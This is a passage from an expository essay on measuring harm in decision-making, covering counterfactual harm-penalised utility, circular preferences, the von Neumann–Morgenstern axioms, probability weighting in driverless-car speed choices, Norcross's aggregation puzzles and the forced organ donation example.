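| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.17 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.67 | 5.00 | 5.83 |

The first scale ranks all three options equally. The second puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, because any cure scores far higher than any infection. The third reverses this order because a latent infection scores nearly as high as a cure. Sawant and Stensrud state that for any order of the options, some scale would produce it. They leave the choice of scale to existing research on measuring patients' preferences, such as work on quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health.

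This is a real drawback, since doctors can often agree which outcome is worse without agreeing how much worse. A rule that only counts people doesn't avoid the problem, because it treats every improvement as equally important, so escaping death counts the same as being cured without nausea.

### Where the circle comes from

Sawant and Stensrud trace the circle to this feature of their rule. In the population of six, each change helps four patients and harms two, for a net gain of two. After three changes, the net gains total six, although every patient is back at the original outcome. Average utility cannot show a total gain here, because its rises and falls must cancel when the hospital returns to its starting point.

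The harm measure of Richens and colleagues accounts for the size of each loss. With a fixed default and a fixed λ, each action has a single expected harm-penalised utility, so the ranking of actions cannot be circular. The ranking can still change with λ. Suppose the default is no treatment and we use the second utility scale. Strong antibiotics leave two of the six patients 2 points worse off each, and weak antibiotics leave four of them 1 point worse off each, so both have an expected harm of 4/6, or about 0.67. At λ = 1, the scores are 5.33 for strong antibiotics, 4.33 for weak antibiotics and 4.17 for no treatment. At λ = 2, weak antibiotics rank below no treatment, and above λ = 2.75 no treatment ranks first.

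The tuberculosis example therefore counts against using the number of patients helped and harmed to decide a series of trials in which a hospital compares each new treatment with the previous winner. It doesn't refute harm-penalised utility with a fixed default.

### When the default is the treatment in use

Sawant and Stensrud measure harm against the existing standard of care, which changes whenever the hospital adopts something new. We can check whether a changing default would also cause trouble for harm measured by size. Write H(a, b) for the expected harm of moving from treatment a to treatment b:

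H(a, b) = E[max{0, U_a − U_b}]

where U_a is the utility a patient would have on treatment a. A harm-averse hospital that now uses a will move to b if

E[U_b] − E[U_a] ≥ λ · H(a, b)

Suppose that it would move from a to b and, once there, from b to c. No patient can lose more by going directly from a to c than the sum of the losses from the two separate steps. A patient whose utility goes from 9 to 6 and then to 4 loses 3 and then 2, and the direct move costs 5. If the second step instead raises utility to 8, the direct move costs only 1, which is less than the 3 lost in the first step. Averaging over patients gives the triangle inequality:

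H(a, c) ≤ H(a, b) + H(b, c)

Adding the hospital's two conditions together then shows that

E[U_c] − E[U_a] ≥ λ · [H(a, b) + H(b, c)] ≥ λ · H(a, c)

so it would also accept the direct move from a to c. It cannot go round in a circle either. For any positive λ, each accepted move that harms anybody raises average utility, and no later move can lower it again.

The number of people harmed also obeys the triangle inequality, because anyone who is worse off after two changes must have become worse off in at least one of them. Counting the people harmed therefore doesn't create a circle by itself. A hospital that required the rise in average utility to exceed λ times the number harmed would also be consistent. The rule in the tuberculosis example creates a circle because it measures the gain by counting people too.

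The remaining problem is a bias towards the status quo. In the two-treatment example, 16 patients in every hundred would live on treatment 1 and die on treatment 2, and for another 16 the reverse is true. Survival rates are equal, so switching in either direction brings no gain and an expected harm of 0.16. For any positive λ, a hospital will therefore keep whichever treatment it already uses. Out of every hundred patients, a hospital using treatment 2 will go on killing ten who would have recovered untreated, which the harm penalty was supposed to prevent. It will prefer treatment 1 only if it goes back to measuring harm against no treatment.

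The bias can also cause deaths. Suppose an old drug saves 80% of patients and a new one saves 90%, with independent outcomes. Switching to the new drug raises survival by 0.10 and has an expected harm of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so a hospital with a λ above 1.25 would keep the old drug. A second hospital with the same λ and evidence would keep the new drug if it had adopted that one first. Ten more of every hundred patients would die at the first hospital than at the second, only because the hospitals started with different drugs.

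Hospitals have good reasons to hesitate before changing treatments, because staff need training and doctors usually know more about the rare side effects of an old drug. A designer can include both factors in the expected utility of a change. They don't justify a further penalty when the evidence on the two drugs is equally good.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Economists have a stricter standard of consistency than the absence of circles. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. They set out conditions under which a person chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. In the form that Koch and colleagues use, there are four:

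- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, she likes p at least as much as r.
- **Independence:** if she prefers p to q, she also prefers a gamble that gives p with some probability and otherwise r to the same gamble with q in place of p.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture is worse.

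Gelman and Mikhaeil claim that utilities based on counterfactual outcomes violate these axioms. Koch and colleagues reply that whether they do depends on what counts as an outcome. They define an outcome to include the action, the person's recorded characteristics, and what would have happened to that person under every action. Two people who die after taking treatment 2 therefore have different outcomes if one would have lived untreated and the other would have died untreated.

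Once outcomes are described this fully, the original theorem applies directly. Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some counterfactual utility represents them, and that utility is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Harm-penalised utility with a fixed default assigns one number to each full description. A chooser who maximises its average therefore satisfies the four axioms, even when she chooses the six-chamber gun.

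The framework requires the chooser to rank every policy in every possible population, including policies that could depend on each patient's potential outcomes. Koch and colleagues give the example of a government that can afford to run a programme in only one of two cities, and so has to compare different populations. They need such comparisons because choices within a single population cannot show whether a type of patient counts for more because the chooser thinks it is common or because the chooser gives it more weight. A doctor choosing a drug for her own patients may have no view on most of these comparisons.

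Koch and colleagues also identify the assumption that would bring the chooser back to ordinary utility. Under it, she is indifferent between two situations if she takes the same action for the same kind of person and the actual outcomes have the same probabilities, whatever would have happened otherwise. For example, two hospitals might give treatment 2 to everyone, and eighty in a hundred patients survive at both. At the first, robust patients are as likely as others to be allergic, while at the second, only patients who were going to die anyway are allergic. The hospitals score equally on ordinary utility, but the second scores higher on harm-penalised utility.

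### From full descriptions back to ordinary choices

In practice, people choose among treatments or gambles with known chances, and no one tells them what would have happened under the alternatives. Koch and colleagues describe two "projections", which are ways to derive preferences among such options from a counterfactual utility.

The menu-dependent projection depends only on the options on offer. This can make choices circular, even when the same utility function applies to every pair and the outcomes are independent. Take three dice with equally likely faces: A has 2, 4 and 9, B has 1, 6 and 8, and C has 3, 5 and 7. If the aim is to roll the higher number, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. The tuberculosis example has the same structure.

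Koch and colleagues adapt a known result to show when this projection is safe. Suppose that swapping the labels of the two options doesn't change the scores, and that preferences must be transitive for every set of lotteries and every way of linking their outcomes. Then the utility must be an ordinary utility of the outcome that occurs plus a term that is the same for both options and so never affects the choice. This agrees with the roulette calculation in which each gun incurs a penalty relative to the other. The hospital that treats its current drug as the default avoids circular preferences only because it gives that drug a special status, so swapping the labels does change the scores.

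The context-dependent projection starts from a fixed list of options, which may include some that are not currently available. Each option gets one score based on the whole list, so the rankings cannot be circular. But the ranking of two options can depend on a third, even if the third is unavailable. Suppose drug A cures everyone, but doctors regret giving it to patients whom a gentler drug C would also have cured. They score A as 1 for each patient C would fail to cure and 0 for everyone else. Drug B cures half of patients and scores 1 for each cure, so its average score is 0.5. If C would cure a quarter of patients, A averages 0.75 and ranks above B. If C would cure three quarters, A averages 0.25 and ranks below B.

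Preferences of this kind can also violate the independence axiom if we describe outcomes only as cured or not cured. Suppose C cures a quarter of patients and scores 0.625 with credit for being gentle. The order is then A, C, B. Giving A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3 would cure half of patients, as B does. Since A is better than C, independence requires this mixture, and therefore B, to be better than C, which contradicts the order. If we describe outcomes fully, there is no violation, because a patient who took B is not in the same situation as a patient who took A or C at random.

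Harm-penalised utility with a fixed default belongs to the second kind. It measures harm against the default even when nobody can choose that default, so the ranking of two treatments can reverse when the default changes but not when another treatment becomes available. The measure proposed by Beckers and colleagues is more sensitive to context because it compares harm against every available alternative.

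### Scoring chances instead of outcomes

Gelman and Mikhaeil propose resolving the roulette paradox with stochastic potential outcomes. Under each action, a person has a probability of surviving but there is no definite fact about whether he would survive, so the scoring applies to the probabilities. As Koch and colleagues write out the rule, the seven-chamber gun scores 1/2 because it gives every player a better chance of survival than the six-chamber gun, which scores 0. The player should therefore choose the seven-chamber gun.

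In an exchange on Gelman's blog, published with *Problems with the "Do no harm" principle in the presence of uncertainty*, Mikhaeil says that this lets a modeller decide which uncertainty belongs to the treatment. In Russian roulette, the treatment is the pistol and not the bullet, so the modeller averages over the bullet's position before scoring anything. Ang Yu, a reader of the paper, points out that researchers already do this under the name of stochastic interventions, and sees the difference as one of naming. Gelman adds examples with several layers of chance, such as physical therapy for sciatica, a kind of nerve pain. The therapy varies between therapists, cannot help patients with some underlying conditions, and works only some of the time for the rest.

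Whether a treatment counts as harmful can depend on the choice of layers. In the two-treatment example, suppose robustness is a fixed trait of the patient but an allergic reaction to treatment 2 is pure chance. Treatment 2 lowers a robust patient's chance of survival from 1 to 0.8, and half of all patients are robust, so the expected harm is 0.1, as before. If recovery is also pure chance, treatment 2 raises everyone's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8 and harms nobody, so it ties with treatment 1 again. Nobody can tell from survival rates in a trial which description is right.

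Koch and colleagues argue that the randomness itself makes no difference, since their theorem needs only a joint distribution and does not depend on where it comes from. What changes the answer is scoring the average outcome instead of averaging the scores, and there is more than one way to do this. The original scores cover only survival (1) and death (0). If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of surviving with the six-chamber and seven-chamber guns, two ways of extending the comparison are

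- +½ if p₁ is larger than p₀, and −1 if it is smaller;
- ½ · (1 − p₀) · p₁ − p₀ · (1 − p₁).

The two formulas agree whenever both chances are 0 or 1. When the chances are 5/6 and 6/7, the first formula gives +½ and favours the safer gun, while the second gives −1/21 and favours the riskier one. Stochastic outcomes therefore resolve the paradox only if the designer has some other reason to choose the first formula.

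Koch and colleagues also show that the first formula always selects the option with the higher chance of survival. The extra weight on harm therefore never changes the choice, and a designer could maximise expected utility instead. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to keep harm aversion while avoiding the paradox, but not for Gelman, who doubts that the extra weight is a good idea.

Their last criticism is that Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal itself breaks the independence axiom. Suppose two populations both receive the seven-chamber gun. In the first, everyone lives with this gun and would die with the other, which scores ½. In the second, everyone dies with this gun and would live with the other, which scores 0. Because the first population scores higher, independence requires a mixture of 40% from the first and 60% from the second to be better than the second alone. But in the mixture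 the average chance of survival is 0.4 with this gun and 0.6 with the other, so the mixture also scores 0. The example involves a preference between populations, which a doctor treating a given group of patients never has to express. But it shows that, once outcomes are described in full, the proposal fails the test that Gelman and Mikhaeil apply to others.

### Whether fuller descriptions answer the objection

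Describing outcomes more fully can make almost any pattern of choice consistent. In the tuberculosis example, Koch and colleagues treat strong antibiotics chosen over no treatment as a different prospect from strong antibiotics rejected in favour of weak ones, so the three choices no longer contradict one another. But a hospital that paid for each change would still lose money and end up with the option it started with. For rules that compare options two at a time, the theorem removes the formal contradiction but does not prevent this loss.

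Koch and colleagues also apply their framework to the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in choices between gambles. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so under the independence axiom the preference should not change. A utility that includes regret at missing a better prize can reproduce both choices, but only if the regret is very large. With the paper's example setting, missing a $4,000 prize and receiving nothing subtracts as much utility as losing about $163,000.

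Gelman agrees that people feel regret, and says on his blog that counterfactual utilities can make sense as psychology, but he rejects them as a guide to how institutions should decide. In a brief May 2026 post about the paper by Koch and colleagues, he did not dispute the theorem, but wrote that he still did not see the appeal of counterfactual utilities and that the decision-theoretic idea of regret had never made sense to him.

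Choices made with a harm penalty are consistent if the default is fixed. The preferences contain no cycle that someone could exploit, and they satisfy the axioms once we count what would have happened otherwise as part of the outcome. The two sides have disagreed from the start about whether it should count. Dawid and Senn think a death is equally bad whatever would have happened otherwise, while Richens and colleagues think it is worse if the patient would have lived without the drug. Koch and colleagues take no side and say that statisticians should not prescribe which utilities decision-makers adopt.

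The theorem doesn't answer the roulette player's complaint either. He wants to live, and a system that hands him the six-chamber gun gives him a worse chance of living, even if its preferences are consistent. Its designer would have to explain why that gun is the default, and in roulette there is no good explanation. A doctor who measures harm against leaving the patient untreated can at least explain her default by pointing out that the patient arrived with the disease, while she chose the drug.

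## Adding up harm across uncertain outcomes and many people

A hospital, a regulator or a car manufacturer often makes one choice that affects thousands of people, so it needs a way to combine harms to different people into a total. The simplest method is to average each person's harm over the possible outcomes and then add up the averages:

Total expected harm = Σ_i Σ_u P(u) · h_i(u)

Here h_i(u) is the harm to person i when the background factors take the values u. If a hospital gives treatment 2 to 1,000 patients, each has an expected harm of 0.1 compared with no treatment, so the total expected harm is 100. Richens and colleagues add up harm this way. Beckers and colleagues think the result often conflicts with what most people would prefer, and they suggest weighting both the probabilities and the people differently.

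### What the sum assumes

The sum treats one unit of harm as equally bad whoever suffers it and ignores how the harm is distributed. For example, one policy is certain to kill one person, a second gives each of 1,000 people a separate 0.1% risk of death, and a third has a 0.1% chance of killing all 1,000 together. All three have a total expected harm of one death.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so treating everyone equally requires a further judgement about how one person's gains compare with another's.

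This argument supports adding up utilities better than it supports adding up harms. Patients who care only about survival are indifferent between treatments 1 and 2. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the hospital should be indifferent too, but a sum of harm-penalised utilities ranks treatment 1 higher for any positive λ. The theorem supports that ranking only if the patients themselves think it is worse to die from a drug than from the disease.

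The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society's preferences need not satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose that Ann and Ben both need the only dose of a drug. Giving it to Ann saves one person, and so does tossing a coin for it. If saving Ann is as good as saving Ben, the independence axiom implies that the coin toss is no better than choosing Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. A defender of the axioms can reply that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from never having had a chance, though the simple sum of harms leaves out this difference. Koch and colleagues answer other objections in a similar way, by describing outcomes more fully.

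### The driverless car

Beckers and colleagues argue that people do not always weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. In their example, a manufacturer must choose the normal speed of its driverless cars. At the speed limit, each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and at 80% of the limit the chance is half that. A passenger's utility is 1 for a quick, safe trip, 0.9 for a slower safe trip, and −1,000,000 for a fatal crash. Most buyers prefer a car that drives at the limit, even after they hear the crash risks.

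The slower speed has the higher expected utility, about 0.4 compared with 0, and it also has the lower expected harm. The table shows the harm of each choice when the default utility is 1.

| Situation | Probability | Harm of driving at the limit | Harm of driving at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash at either speed | 999,999 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Crash only at the limit | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1,000,000.9 | 0 |
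| Crash at both speeds | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected harm** | | **about 0.5** | **about 0.1** |

To match the buyers' preference, Beckers and colleagues use probability weighting, which replaces each probability p with a weight w(p) before averaging:

Weighted expected harm = Σ_u w(P(u)) · h(u)

People tend to treat the chance of a fatal crash as if it were zero. If w(1/2,000,000) = 0 and w(999,999/1,000,000) = 1, driving at the limit has a weighted harm of 0 and driving more slowly has a weighted harm of 0.1, so driving at the limit counts as less harmful. This remains true as long as people treat the one-in-two-million risk as less than about one in ten million, a fifth of its true size.

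The buyers may prefer the faster car because their utilities differ from those in the example, not because they distort the probabilities. The example's utilities make death about ten million times as bad as a slow trip. If a passenger thought death was only a million times as bad, the faster car would have the higher expected utility. The preference for speed does not show which explanation is correct.

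### What happens when small risks count as zero

Over 100 million trips, about 100 passengers would die at the speed limit and about 50 at the lower speed. A manufacturer that treats the extra one-in-two-million risk per trip as zero ignores about 50 deaths. It can be practically certain that its choice will kill people, even though each passenger can say that his own risk on one trip is negligible.

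With ordinary probabilities, one can add up harm across trips before or after averaging over outcomes and get the same total, but with weighted probabilities the order matters. Rounding the risk of each trip to zero gives a total of zero, while estimating deaths across the whole fleet first gives a probability too large to ignore. The same problem arises for a single passenger. Someone who makes 50,000 trips in a lifetime has a total risk of nearly 5% at the speed limit and about 2.5% at the lower speed, and few people would ignore that difference.

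The weighted score also depends on how finely the model divides the possibilities. We could split the no-crash case into two million equally likely versions that differ only in some irrelevant detail, such as the exact weather. Each would have a probability of just under one in two million. If probabilities this small get zero weight, the harm of driving slowly also disappears from the score, and the two speeds tie. A modeller can avoid this by applying the weights to the probability of suffering at least a given amount of harm, as later theories of probability weighting do.

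### Describing judgements and justifying policies

People tend to underweight rare events they know from experience and overweight those they only read about, according to research that Beckers and colleagues cite. A recent bad experience can reverse the underweighting, so a driver who has just lost a relative in a crash may overestimate the danger. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, quotes a finding that people greatly overweight small probabilities of emotionally charged outcomes.

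These patterns help predict how people will react to a policy, but they do not justify the policy. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Beckers and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that deaths increased significantly as a result. A transport agency that shared the public's fear of flying would have encouraged the more dangerous choice.

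Beckers and colleagues suggest that underweighting a probability may sometimes reflect a reasonable value judgement. People consider driving part of a normal life, so they may accept higher risks from driving than from a factory that produces poisonous gas. This is a good reason to treat the two activities differently, but a designer can account for it by assigning more utility to being able to drive. Changing the probability instead hides the value judgement and gives a false impression of how many people will die.

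The opposite argument is that if a policy frightens millions of people, their anxiety is a real harm even if the danger is tiny. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021) take no side in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, but report that experts disagree about whether governments should protect people against largely imaginary risks. Here too, a designer can count the anxiety as a separate harm and leave the probability of death unchanged.

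### One certain victim or a hundred small risks

Heidari and colleagues use probability weighting to explain why people prefer some ways of sharing a fixed amount of harm to others. They assume that everyone who suffers harm loses one unit. If person i has a probability p_i of suffering it, the perceived harm of the policy is

w(p_1) + w(p_2) + … + w(p_n)

For w they often use a function proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec:

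w(p) = exp(−β · (−ln p)^α)

Here α controls the function's curvature and β controls its height. When β = 1 and α is below 1, people overweight probabilities below about 0.37 and underweight higher ones. The table shows the perceived harm when a policy will harm exactly one person and everyone at risk is equally likely to be the victim.

| People at risk | Risk to each | Perceived harm (α = 0.9) | Perceived harm (α = 0.5) |
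|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.20 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.92 | 11.70 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that, when β = 1 and the risks add up to 1, giving two people a 50% risk each produces the lowest possible score for every α below 1. For small probabilities, the curve flattens as it rises, so moving two small risks onto one person lowers the score. For large probabilities, it gets steeper as it rises, so making two large risks equal lowers the score. At most two people can have a risk above 0.37, and the score is lowest when each of them has half the total risk.

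The closest match to the model is a lethal injection machine that some US states used for a time. It had two sets of syringes and two operators, and a computer chose at random which set to inject, then erased the record. If the harm is each operator's guilt at having killed someone, the machine gave each a 50% chance of being responsible. The example suits the model because neither operator ever learns which of them was responsible, so the uncertainty continues to matter to both.

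Heidari and colleagues' other main example is the American military draft. Men were once eligible from 18 to 26 and spent those years not knowing whether they would have to serve. Later rules called up 20-year-olds first, which concentrated each man's risk in one year. The model can explain the change, but so can the practical value of knowing sooner, since a man who is probably safe from the draft can start a career. The paper presents these cases as suggestive evidence, not as proof that officials had probability weighting in mind.

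The model does not explain why people are especially troubled by an identified victim, because overweighting small risks makes spreading a risk look worse. With α = 0.9, a policy that kills one known person for certain scores 1, while a policy that gives each of 100 people a 1% risk of death scores 1.92. The model therefore ranks killing the known person as less harmful. The ranking is the same if each of the 100 faces a risk of only 0.5%, which scores 1.13, even though the expected number of deaths is then only 0.5.

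Some philosophers doubt that identifying the victim should matter at all. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) imagines that accidents at power plants kill all but a handful of people in New York. In one version, the governor has the survivors rounded up, records their names and kills them. In another, he destroys the city with a hydrogen bomb, so nobody can ever find out who had survived the accidents. The survivors' deaths are no less bad in the second version just because their names are unknown.

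Norcross also describes a case with no particular victim. Two prisoners, Smith and Jones, are due to die by poison gas at noon. A computer will choose one of them at random and close the air vent to his cell, but an official unplugs it a minute early, and both die. If the choice would have been truly random, there is no fact about which prisoner the computer would have saved. Adding up expected harm still gives a sensible result, because each prisoner lost a 50% chance of living, which adds up to one expected death.

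### Norcross's cycle

Weighting probabilities and adding up small harms come together in a puzzle by the same philosopher. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, considers three possible harms:

- **A:** one person dies prematurely.
- **B:** five million people each have a moderate headache for a day.
- **C:** five million people each have a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Many people think a death is worse than any number of headaches. They also think that a third outcome is worse than the death, and that enough headaches are worse than this third outcome. These judgements form a circle. Norcross accepts the last two and concludes that enough headaches can be worse than a death.

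The simple sum avoids the circle. Suppose a death has a harm of 1 and a headache has a harm of h. A scores 1, B scores 5,000,000 × h, and C scores 5, because five people die on average. B is worse than C only if h is greater than one millionth, in which case B is also worse than A. Someone who insists that one death is worse than five million headaches must give a headache a harm of less than one five-millionth, and so accept that C is worse than B.

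Beckers and colleagues reply that people have different situations in mind when they judge C. To support the claim that the headaches (B) are worse than C, Norcross describes five million people driving to get headache medicine, a familiar risk that people treat as almost zero. To support the claim that C is worse than the death (A), he describes poisonous gas in a city, a frightening new risk that people overweight. Because people weight the two risks differently, their judgments are not circular. They rank the gas as worst, followed by the death, the headaches and the drive.

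This plausibly explains why people make these judgements, but if the weight for the driving risk is close to zero, it has the uncomfortable consequence that one certain death is worse than five million car journeys that kill five people on average. Norcross could also ask people to compare all three harms using the same kind of risk. Someone who still made all three judgements would again be ranking the harms in a circle, and different weights for driving and gas would not help.

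Weighting probabilities can't support the claim that a death is worse than *any* number of headaches, because the headaches are certain and there is no small probability to discount. If a headache does one ten-millionth as much harm as a death, five million headaches add up to less harm than a death, but 20 million add up to more.

### Harms too small to count

Norcross also argues, through a chain of comparisons, that enough minor harms can be worse than a death. Enough headaches are worse than a sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than a broken one, and so on through more serious injuries, until enough mutilations are worse than a death. If "worse than" is transitive, then enough headaches are also worse than a death.

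Norcross adds that most people already accept similar trade-offs. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Higher limits mainly make travel more convenient for many drivers, but they also lead to the deaths of a smaller number of people. One possible difference he considers between this choice and killing someone to prevent headaches is that road users accept the risks of driving. He replies that the victims also include children and people who never travel by car but die from the extra pollution.

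Other philosophers think that some harms are too small to outweigh a death, however many people suffer them. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. Under this principle, a decision-maker first discards every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim, then chooses the option that satisfies the remaining claims with the greatest total strength.

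*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015), a later article, explains which claims to discard. Suppose a man could use his own resources to save either himself from paraplegia or a stranger from death. It is permissible for him to save himself, so paraplegia is serious enough to count against a death, and preventing enough cases of it can take priority over saving a life. It would not be permissible for him to let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so preventing headaches, however many, can never take priority over saving a life.

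The article reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Of these, 63.9% said preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a young adult's life, but preventing headaches never could. 31.2% said neither could, and 4.1% said both could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is not representative of the general population, and probably not of philosophers either, since people interested in this question were more likely to respond.

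A ranking based on this principle can depend on which options are available. Headaches count in a choice between preventing a million of them and treating one sprained ankle, but no longer count if a life is also at stake. Voorhoeve defends the principle against this objection. The harm measure of Beckers and colleagues has the same kind of sensitivity to other options, since treatment 1 becomes harmful once treatment 2 is available.

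The principle is also hard to apply to risks. Voorhoeve considers only choices with certain results, but C in Norcross's puzzle involves five million small chances of death. If each person's claim reflects only a one-in-a-million risk of death, all five million claims may be too weak to count against one certain death, even though about five people will die. If we instead count the claims of the people who will eventually die, each claim is as strong as that of the person in A. The designer of a driverless car would have to choose between these two readings, because almost every decision about speed involves tiny risks to many people.

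### A penalty for harming particular groups

Beckers and colleagues propose a different change to the sum to deal with unfair distributions of harm. They imagine two policies that each harm 1,000 out of 100,000 people, by one unit per person. One harms people effectively at random, and the other harms only members of a particular group, such as poor African Americans. The total harm is the same, but most people would object more strongly to the second policy.

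To reflect this, the designer lists groups in advance and chooses two numbers, α and β, which are unrelated to those in Prelec's function. The total harm increases by α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than β.

Suppose a listed group has 5,000 members, α is 500 and β is 0.1. The average harm across the whole population is 1,000/100,000 = 0.01.

| | Members of the group harmed | Average harm in the group | Excess over the population | Total with penalty |
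|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm spread at random | about 50 | 0.01 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Harm concentrated | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1,500 |

The penalty makes the concentrated policy as bad as harming 1,500 people at random. A system using this total would harm up to 500 more people to avoid concentrating the harm on the group. Whoever chooses α has to decide whether fairness justifies that additional harm.

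One weakness is that the penalty starts abruptly. In this example it applies once the policy harms more than 550 members of the group. Harming one more member and one fewer outsider can therefore add 500 to the total, although the number of people harmed stays the same. The penalty doesn't grow as the harm becomes more concentrated, so harming 551 members and 449 outsiders scores the same as harming 1,000 members. It also doesn't grow when a policy harms two listed groups instead of one. If every available policy harms some listed group, they all receive the same penalty and only the simple sum affects the choice. A penalty that grew gradually with the difference in average harm would avoid the jump.

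Another problem is that the rule applies no penalty for harm to a group that nobody thought to list. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a new motorway that may do most of its damage to one mixed, middle-class neighbourhood, a group that ordinary fairness rules might miss. They suggest that the list could include every group of up to five people, to protect small groups from bearing most of the harm. But that includes groups of one, so the rule would then apply whenever any single person's expected harm was more than β above the average.

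With such a list, the timing of a lottery can change the total. Norcross compares two laws, each of which condemns two people from the electoral roll to death. Under one law, officials will draw the names at random after it passes. Under the other, they drew the names a few minutes before the vote, and the victims are Fred and Barney. Norcross thinks the timing obviously makes no moral difference. But if the system calculates expected harm at the time of the vote, the penalty applies only to the second law, because Fred and Barney are certain to die under it, even though both draws are equally fair.

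### Forced organ donation

How a system adds up harm matters most when it can save several people by killing one. In a standard philosophical example, which Beckers and colleagues discuss, Billy is a healthy man walking past a hospital where five patients will die without transplants, each needing a different organ. If the hospital kills Billy and takes his organs, all five will live. If life scores 1 and death scores 0, killing Billy has a total utility of 5 and leaving him alone has a total of 1, so maximising expected utility means killing him.

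Beckers and colleagues argue that minimising harm gives the opposite answer. They assume that, by default, each person continues in their current state of health. Killing Billy would leave him worse off than this default, while leaving him alone would harm nobody. This conclusion depends on how the patients' default is defined. Their current state of health will kill them, so their deaths are not a harm if the default is the natural course of their illness. If the default is instead to be alive, each patient who dies is worse off than the default and would have lived if the hospital had taken Billy's organs. Leaving Billy alone then harms five people under the formula that Beckers and colleagues use, while taking his organs harms one.

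This is a serious difficulty because they chose the more demanding default, a cured patient, for the two-treatment example. They chose it because effective treatments exist, and that reason applies equally to transplants. To protect Billy, a designer has to explain why the five patients are not entitled to expect a cure that requires his organs. That explanation would draw on Billy's rights, which the harm formula does not include.

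Harm-penalised utility gives a different result, which depends on λ. If the default is leaving Billy alone, taking his organs causes one unit of harm and scores 5 − λ, while leaving him alone scores 1. The system therefore spares Billy only if λ is above 4. But a λ that high also makes it withhold treatment 2 when the only alternative is no treatment, which happens whenever λ is above 3.

| λ | Take Billy's organs? | Give treatment 2 instead of no treatment? |
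|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | yes | yes |
| Between 3 and 4 | yes | no |
| Above 4 | no | no |

Most people would probably want the hospital to offer treatment 2 and leave Billy alone, but no value of λ gives both answers. Taking Billy's organs saves five people for each one it kills, while treatment 2 saves four, so any penalty based only on this ratio that rules out taking the organs also rules out the treatment. The important difference is who bears the risk. Treatment 2 raises every patient's own chance of survival, and a patient can agree to take it, whereas taking Billy's organs benefits only other people.

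A group penalty can distinguish the two cases. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating Billy as a group of one that would suffer disproportionate harm. Suppose we add such a penalty to harm-penalised utility, with λ = 1, α = 5 and β = 0.5. Billy's expected harm is 1 and the average among the six people is 1/6, so the penalty applies. Taking his organs then scores 5 − 1 − 5 = −1, so the hospital does not take them. If nobody knows who is allergic, all patients on treatment 2 have the same expected harm of 0.1, so the penalty does not apply. The treatment then scores 0.7 per patient, compared with 0.5 for no treatment.

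But any finite penalty fails to protect Billy once his organs could save enough people. If they could save eight, taking them would score 8 − 1 − 5 = 2, and the hospital would kill him. Heidari and colleagues set such cases aside, because in their model how a policy distributes harm does not change how much harm it causes.

An infinite λ would protect Billy however many people needed his organs. Norcross rejects the similar idea that killing one person is worse than letting any number die, because it implies that killing one person is worse than letting everyone in the universe die, including that person. In medicine, an infinite λ would rule out any drug that might kill a patient who would otherwise have lived, even if it saved thousands. A narrower rule against taking organs without consent would protect Billy and still let the hospital offer treatment 2 to patients who accept the risk.
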